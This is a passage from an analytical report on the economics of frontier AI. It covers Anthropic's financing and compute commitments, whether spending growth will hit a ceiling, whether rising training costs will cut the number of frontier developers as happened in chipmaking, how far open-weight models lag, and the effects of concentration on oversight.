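Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company still had on hand $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In early November it was preparing to go public, reportedly to raise another $100 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026).

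But at these growth rates, even a huge reserve doesn't last long. In the third scenario, spending on computing overtakes revenue in about May 2027. The $146.6 billion would cover the gap until about the end of October 2028, ignoring salaries and all other non-computing costs. The extra $100 billion would last less than four more months, because by then the gap would be around $300 billion a year and widening.

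Debt lets a developer use far more computing than its cash would buy. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the United States, more than five times its annualised revenue, which was less than $9 billion. By comparison, TSMC's bet on Apple in 2010 was about 70% of TSMC's revenue.

According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), other companies then borrowed nearly all of the $50 billion. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed AI chips, called TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last.

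Developers finance the buildings with separate loans. At five sites, they borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A firm called Fluidstack will rent the data centres, and Anthropic will use them. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Customers such as Apple and Tesla gave a chipmaker enough confidence to build factories. In AI, suppliers are using their own good credit to back a customer, because they profit from the chips it will use.

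Some suppliers also invest directly. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to put $5 billion into Anthropic, with an option to add $20 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computing in the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If Anthropic paid in equal yearly amounts, Amazon's full $25 billion would cover the first two and a half years. Part of Amazon's cloud revenue would then be its own money coming back, which would make demand from end customers look stronger than it is.

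Contracts signed years in advance don't provide an AI company with cash, but they give other companies a reason to build the computing capacity it needs. They also cost less than buying computing at short notice. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had to buy $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It expects to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity.

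### If revenue disappoints

Anthropic's obligations are far more certain than its income. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualised revenue. Most of that is for computing, and the total is spread over about two decades. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion on top of that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

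Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than the company has committed to spend on compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The company is trying to close this gap by offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

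A small error in a growth forecast can leave an AI developer with far more computing than it needs. If a developer buys enough computing for sales to grow 10% a month for two years, it is planning for an almost tenfold increase. If sales grow 8% a month instead, they rise only 6.3-fold, and the developer has 55% more computing than it needs. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has warned about this risk, and according to 24/7 Wall St., a company that buys too much capacity can go out of business.

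Anthropic could first let its short-term contracts lapse. They made up about half of its computing costs in the third quarter, so it has a lot of room to cut. But as it replaces them with long-term contracts, it will lose the ability to cut costs quickly. A developer in that position, like the owner of a half-empty fab, has fixed payments and a strong incentive to cut prices.

Prices are already under pressure. New models and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. OpenAI cut the price of two models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

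If Anthropic couldn't pay, its suppliers and lenders would share the loss. For example, if it defaulted on the TPU lease with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the used chips sold for $10 billion, the senior lenders would take that $10 billion, Broadcom would owe them the other $20 billion, and the junior lenders would lose their whole $4.5 billion. Broadcom would also lose a major customer for new chips, probably while other AI companies were cutting their orders too.

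The damage would then spread to chipmakers, as cloud companies with spare capacity stopped buying chips. A guarantee from Broadcom or Google protects a lender if a single developer runs into trouble, but it is worth less in a slump that also hurts the guarantor's business.

### Power, chips and deliberate delays

Spending can also slow for non-financial reasons. Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint on the 2030 cluster, which would need nine gigawatts, more than any industrial site has ever used. Developers can get around this by spreading a training run over several sites.

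The supply of chips is also a limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share of the total, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their combined share was 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years.

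A developer may also choose to delay a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic had more than $140 billion available, so it could have afforded to start on time. A pause like this could be mistaken for a spending ceiling in data on training runs.

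### Do forecasters expect a ceiling soon?

Some people in the industry think money is already the main constraint on building AI data centres, and The Information describes it as a bigger bottleneck than computing itself. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Together these imply investment of around $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives whose companies have to raise such money, so they feel the problem more sharply than Amazon or Google would.

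Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's loans comes to the opposite conclusion for the near term. Epoch AI argues that if lenders would finance $50 billion for a company with $9 billion in revenue, they should finance much more now that the company has grown several times larger. The loans are good evidence that lenders are willing, but weaker evidence that they are right, since Anthropic's revenue rose sharply soon after they agreed and nobody has yet seen how such loans perform in a bad year. Cottier and colleagues also thought in 2024 that growth was unlikely to stall within a few years, and they have been right so far.

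Epoch AI's longer-term forecast is much less optimistic. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can keep growing quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's computing. After that, quadrupling their computing every year would require total investment in AI to more than double every year, even though chips keep improving. If investment is $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029, over 3% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that computing can't keep growing at this pace unless AI changes the economy dramatically.

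AI investment is already approaching 1% of world output, which was Gordon Moore's guess at the limit for chip sales. The arithmetic against several more years of fourfold growth is much stronger than the case for a limit at any particular percentage, because it doesn't require guessing what investors will tolerate.

You and Bye don't commit to either outcome. They point out that if the leading developers' revenue kept tripling, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI will have reshaped the economy.

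Spending growth therefore seems likely to slow before 2030, but that doesn't mean spending would fall. If investment levelled off at $1 trillion a year, cloud companies would still add an enormous amount of computing capacity every year, with better chips each time. Developers could keep training larger models, but less often or with smaller increases in size. A fall in revenue would be far more disruptive, because the payments on today's clusters would continue.

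## Whether rising training costs leave fewer frontier AI developers

Rising training costs have not yet reduced the number of companies that can build a frontier AI model. About four developers are within six months of the best model, and at least six are within a year, compared with two or three in 2020. High costs keep most companies out of the top few places, but a follower can usually match a leader's model within a year for much less than the leader spent.

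### The argument that AI will follow chips

The number of companies making leading-edge chips fell from about 25 to three. Frontier AI would consolidate in the same way only if the smallest budget that keeps a developer competitive rose faster than the revenue each developer can expect. The spending would also have to be sunk, and reaching the same quality for much less money would have to be impossible.

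Vipra and Korinek made an early version of this argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), six months after GPT-4 came out. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so the average cost falls as sales grow. They thought this pushed the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected fierce competition behind the frontier, where developers need fewer chips and more engineers have the right skills. Google had already merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, mainly to avoid duplicating work.

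A year later, many more developers seemed to be competing at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. They still expected rising costs to reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size could support, but they said the market might grow as fast as costs, and they didn't know which effect would be stronger.

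### Counting the developers near the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on how close a company's models must be to the best. The table below counts a company if, by the date shown, it had announced a language model at least as capable as the world's best model of a year earlier. Google Brain and DeepMind count as one because they had the same owner. No common test covers the early models well, so the figures up to 2023 are estimates based on what developers published at the time.

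| Date | Developers within a year of the best | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 2 or 3 | Estimate: OpenAI, Google, perhaps Microsoft |
| End of 2021 | About 5 | Estimate: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft with Nvidia, AI21 Labs, Baidu |
| End of 2022 | 3 to 5 | Estimate: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, perhaps Cohere and Microsoft |
| End of 2023 | 6 to 9 | Estimate: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Inflection, Mistral and up to three Chinese companies |
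| November 2024 | 8 to 16 | Korinek and Vipra's 16, less those that beat only the original GPT-4 |
| End of 2025 | At least 8 | Epoch AI's scores: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai |
| May 2026 | At least 8 | Epoch AI's scores: the same list, with Meta in place of DeepSeek |
| November 2026 | At least 6 | Estimate: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai |

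The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number. OpenAI's o3, the best model in May 2025, scores 147.3. A year later, at least eight companies had a model that scored as high. The last row is lower only because it leaves out companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose recent models have no comparable score. Some of these companies probably qualify.

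With a limit of six months instead of a year, the count is about four both at the end of 2025 and in May 2026. It includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both times, along with xAI in 2025 and Meta in 2026.

Counts with much looser criteria have risen quickly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2026 that the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best model available at one or more price points rose from two to eight in three years. This second count is weaker evidence about the frontier because it can include companies with cheap, middling models.

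Under the earlier count of chipmakers, a company usually had two years or more to catch up. That is more lenient than a six-month or one-year rule, but the count still fell to three.

Companies have joined the AI frontier as well as left it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the world's three top-ranked models. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Meta had fallen well behind by 2025 but came back in April 2026 with Muse Spark. In July 2026 the startup Thinking Machines released a large model called Inkling, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

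Other developers gave up or changed course. In 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying competitive was an important reason for all three deals. Germany's Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete in large models that year, and China's 01.AI, which had been close to the top, stopped training its largest models soon afterwards. S&P Global (2026) looked at 14 companies that had once been front-runners in generative AI and found that nine had stalled.

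Some companies have stopped developing frontier AI because of rising costs, as the comparison with chipmaking predicts. But new companies have replaced them, which rarely happened in leading-edge chipmaking.

### Is the cost of competing outgrowing revenue?

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the cost of a final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, faster than the average of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. But revenue has also grown very fast, so the number of companies it could support hasn't clearly fallen.

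OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year at recent rates. By the estimates in the previous section, a developer needs about $32 billion a year to pay for its own one-gigawatt data centre, or $17 billion to rent one. Revenue of $108 billion could support three developers that each own a data centre of that size, or six that rent. This is only a rough guide, because the two companies need several gigawatts each and the $108 billion leaves out other developers' sales.

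The direction of change is easier to estimate. If AI revenue triples every year while the hardware for a leading cluster costs 1.9 times as much, the number of developers the market can support grows by more than half each year. If revenue instead grows by only 50% a year, that number halves in about three years. A slowdown in revenue could therefore lead suddenly to the kind of consolidation seen in chipmaking.

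A large market also helps a developer only if it can charge more than its costs. In November 2024 the leading models were so similar that this was difficult. Korinek and Vipra used a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. If one model's rating is Δ points higher, the chance that people prefer its answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The top model was 37 points ahead of the second, which gave it a 55% chance of beating it. Customers had little reason to pay much extra for such a small lead, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. When rivals with near-identical products cut prices that far, none of them earns back the cost of training.

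Prices have kept falling since then. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Several business customers told Axios that they avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch. By contrast, TSMC's chief executive estimates that a chip designer may need five years to change foundries.

Easy switching lets new developers enter the market but makes it harder for all developers to survive. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with online platforms, where many companies lost money for years until only one or a few were left. But they note that a person gains little from other people using the same chatbot, whereas a social network is useless without other users. One company is therefore less likely to take the whole AI market.

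For now, outside money keeps more developers going than AI revenue alone would. Google and Meta can pay for models with advertising revenue. Investors also back several developers at once. The venture capital firm Sequoia has put money into seven AI labs, according to tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation*. Even ASML, the maker of EUV scanners, led a €1.7 billion investment in the French developer Mistral in 2025, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports.

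### How much of the spending is sunk?

A failed training run costs a developer much less than a failed fab costs a chipmaker. The run uses up only a small part of the cluster's value, and the developer can train another model on the cluster or rent it out, as xAI did. But a developer with a long lease has to keep paying for the cluster after a failed run.

A successful model, though, loses its value much faster than a fab. The OECD finds that a model usually offers the best quality for its price for only a few months. A $20 billion fab that pays for itself over five years has to earn about $330 million a month above its running costs. A $1 billion model that rivals match after four months has to earn $250 million a month, even though it cost a twentieth as much. An old fab can also keep earning for years, while few customers will pay much for a two-year-old model.

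Unlike chips, a finished model can be copied cheaply, which strengthens the case for natural monopoly. A fab can start perhaps 420,000 wafers a year, and a customer that can't get any of them may have to go to another chipmaker. But a developer can copy its model to as many data centres as it can afford, so one company could in principle supply the whole world with a single model. Vipra and Korinek note that this would avoid the waste of training several models for the same job.

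But it can also work against the leader. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, thousands of companies can run it without paying for the training. Chipmakers don't face this problem, because a competitor with TSMC's complete instructions for making 2 nm chips would still need a 2 nm fab.

In practice, a shortage of computing capacity stops any leading developer from serving everyone. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computing per task than a simple chatbot does. As long as the leader has to ration access to its best model, rivals will have customers.

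### Cheaper ways to reach the same quality

The chip comparison is weakest in its last assumption, that there is no cheaper route. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, and computing is getting cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that in 2026 a developer could spend less than ten million dollars to replicate a model that cost tens of millions in 2023.

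Suppose the cost of matching a given model falls tenfold in three years, or about 2.15-fold a year, while the cost of the leading run rises 2.4-fold a year. If today's leading run costs F, then matching the best model of L years ago costs

F ÷ (2.4 × 2.15)^L

If F is $1 billion, the final training run costs about $580 million for a developer four months behind the frontier, $440 million for one six months behind, $190 million for one a year behind, and less than $40 million for one two years behind. This may be why about four companies are within six months of the frontier and about eight are within a year. The formula covers only the final run, and followers also have to pay for experiments.

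Followers can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote for governments, describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from the best systems. It also gives a cost of about $10,000 for the last stage of one such project at DeepSeek, which excludes the expensive training before it.

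Distillation has limits. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1. But the smallest version scored only 34% on a difficult science test, against 72% for R1. Early imitations of ChatGPT had a similar weakness, since they sounded much like the original but had far less of its knowledge.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing can keep up. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. New algorithms don't close the rest of the gap, because the leaders invent many of them and can also copy the followers'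 ideas.

This conclusion is about catching up with the frontier. Staying a few months behind is much easier, and a small developer can do that without ever catching up.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time, covering the main training run and the shorter stages after it, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In early 2025 many people took the figure as proof that frontier AI had become cheap.

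The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. The run used 2,048 chips for about two months. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster cost about $80 million. If the run accounted for 12% to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the computing for all the research behind V3 would have cost $24 million to $46 million.

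The $5.6 million is a reasonable price for one final training run. GPT-4's final run cost an estimated $40 million, so the saving was real, but it came 21 months later. Some people compared the $5.6 million with an American company's entire budget, which covers more than a final run. R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, was V3 with further training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI also considers many of the claims about how little R1 cost overstated.

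### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones on general tests, and somewhat further behind at hacking. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between Chinese models and the frontier.

| What was compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, 2024 | 5 to 22 months, depending on the task | Epoch AI |
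| Open-weight and closed models, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models in cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK government's AI institute |
| Open-weight and closed models in cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

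The 2024 range is from *Beyond the Binary* (2026), and the British estimate is from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The October figures are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the last row is from its *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the open-weight lag at about a year, longer than most of these estimates.

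The figures in the table all measure how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. In June 2026, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with an OpenAI model only 3.4 months older. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). If the leaders have just made a big advance, the measured lag will understate how far behind the followers are.

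The gap between open and closed models has tended to widen when closed developers make a breakthrough and then narrow again, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 40 on a set of tests where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 had scored 94, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

The most recent catch-up was in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Two months earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These results don't refute Amodei's estimate, because developers choose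 which tests to publish and general tests don't measure hacking. Still, K3 was clearly close to the best American models.

### Could the followers fall away?

The followers' success depends partly on the leaders' spending. A developer can distil a model only after someone has built it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can't directly advance the frontier. Followers also save money because a leader has already shown what works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, several rivals had their own within months. If the leaders stopped investing, the followers would catch up and then face the full cost of going further.

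A leader could also keep its best models unreleased. Published estimates of the lag cover only models that outsiders can test. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the best released model, and the leader holds a better finished model for six months before releasing it, the true gap is up to ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that outsiders know little about the models companies use internally.

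Those hidden models may help widen the gap. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a developer with better AI uses it to build the next model faster than its rivals can. Chipmaking has no close equivalent, because a 2 nm fab doesn't design the next node. A strong feedback loop could sharply reduce the number of frontier developers even if training costs stop rising.

Access to chips is a more immediate problem. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics chips, the main type used for AI, at 90% in 2023. American export controls also make it hard for Chinese developers to buy the best chips. They can rent computing abroad or smuggle chips, and China may eventually make good ones, but Epoch AI thinks the gap with American developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It could well widen as American companies finish their largest data centres.

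The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies continuing to publish them. Meta was the best-known advocate of open weights in 2024 but later released Muse Spark as a closed model. Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. A company behind the leader publishes its model partly because few people would pay for the second-best one, and it no longer has that reason if it takes the lead.

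None of these replies shows that the followers are now falling further behind. The general lag was three months in late 2025 and four in early 2026, which is hardly a change given how rough the measurements are. The most serious reply is that there may be much better unreleased models, because the usual tests would miss them.

### Which part of AI resembles a fab?

The computing cluster is still the closest match for a fab, and the cloud company that owns it resembles a foundry. Training a model is more like developing a chipmaking process, except that rivals can copy the result within months.

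| | Leading-edge fab | Training run | Large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | More than $20 billion | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Up to $35 billion |
| Value to others if the owner fails | Low without the right process and customers | Low, unless the model is good | High while computing is scarce |
| Output | Limited by its machines | Unlimited copies | Limited by its chips and power |
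| Useful life | Decades, on older products | Months near the frontier | Several years |
| Can a follower copy it cheaply? | No | Yes, after a delay | No |

Consolidation like that in chipmaking is therefore more likely among the companies that own computing power than among AI developers, and it has largely happened already. Three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market in 2023, according to the OECD. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026, which few newcomers could match.

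Foundries let new chip designers start up without owning a fab, and cloud providers can similarly let new AI developers start up without owning data centers. According to Epoch AI, Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity and don't use all of it for frontier models. A new developer with enough money could rent some of it.

The comparison with foundries is imperfect, however, because TSMC promises not to compete with its customers, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the same company can be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor. If the few cloud companies that own scarce computing power began to keep it for themselves, there would soon be few frontier developers too. Google is already well placed to do this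 because it also designs its own AI chips.

### What fewer developers would mean for oversight

A regulator can inspect four developers more easily than 40. A company that isn't afraid of losing its lead may also spend longer on safety tests, and a few companies can agree on a delay more easily than many can. Vipra and Korinek therefore take seriously the argument that one responsible developer would be safer than a race. They suggest that competition authorities explain which safety agreements between rivals are legal, so that companies don't avoid useful agreements for fear of breaking the law.

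They also give reasons to worry about concentration. A company with monopoly profits can afford to build more powerful models sooner. It can lobby harder for rules that suit it, and governments may hesitate to punish a company they depend on. If most of the economy uses one model, a single fault could do damage across it at once. Fewer outside experts would be able to check the developer's safety claims, because most people with experience of such models would work for it.

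Which side is right depends a lot on whether the remaining developers are careful, which nobody can guarantee. But the market now has a few leaders and a larger group close behind, so neither side's argument fully applies. Strict rules for the top four developers would slow the most capable models, but an open-weight developer might publish a similar model four to seven months later, and users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack.

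Overseeing the leaders would still be worthwhile, because those months give software companies time to fix weaknesses and governments time to prepare. Regulators could gain more by also watching the large clusters, which are much harder to copy than a model and have fewer owners than there are developers.
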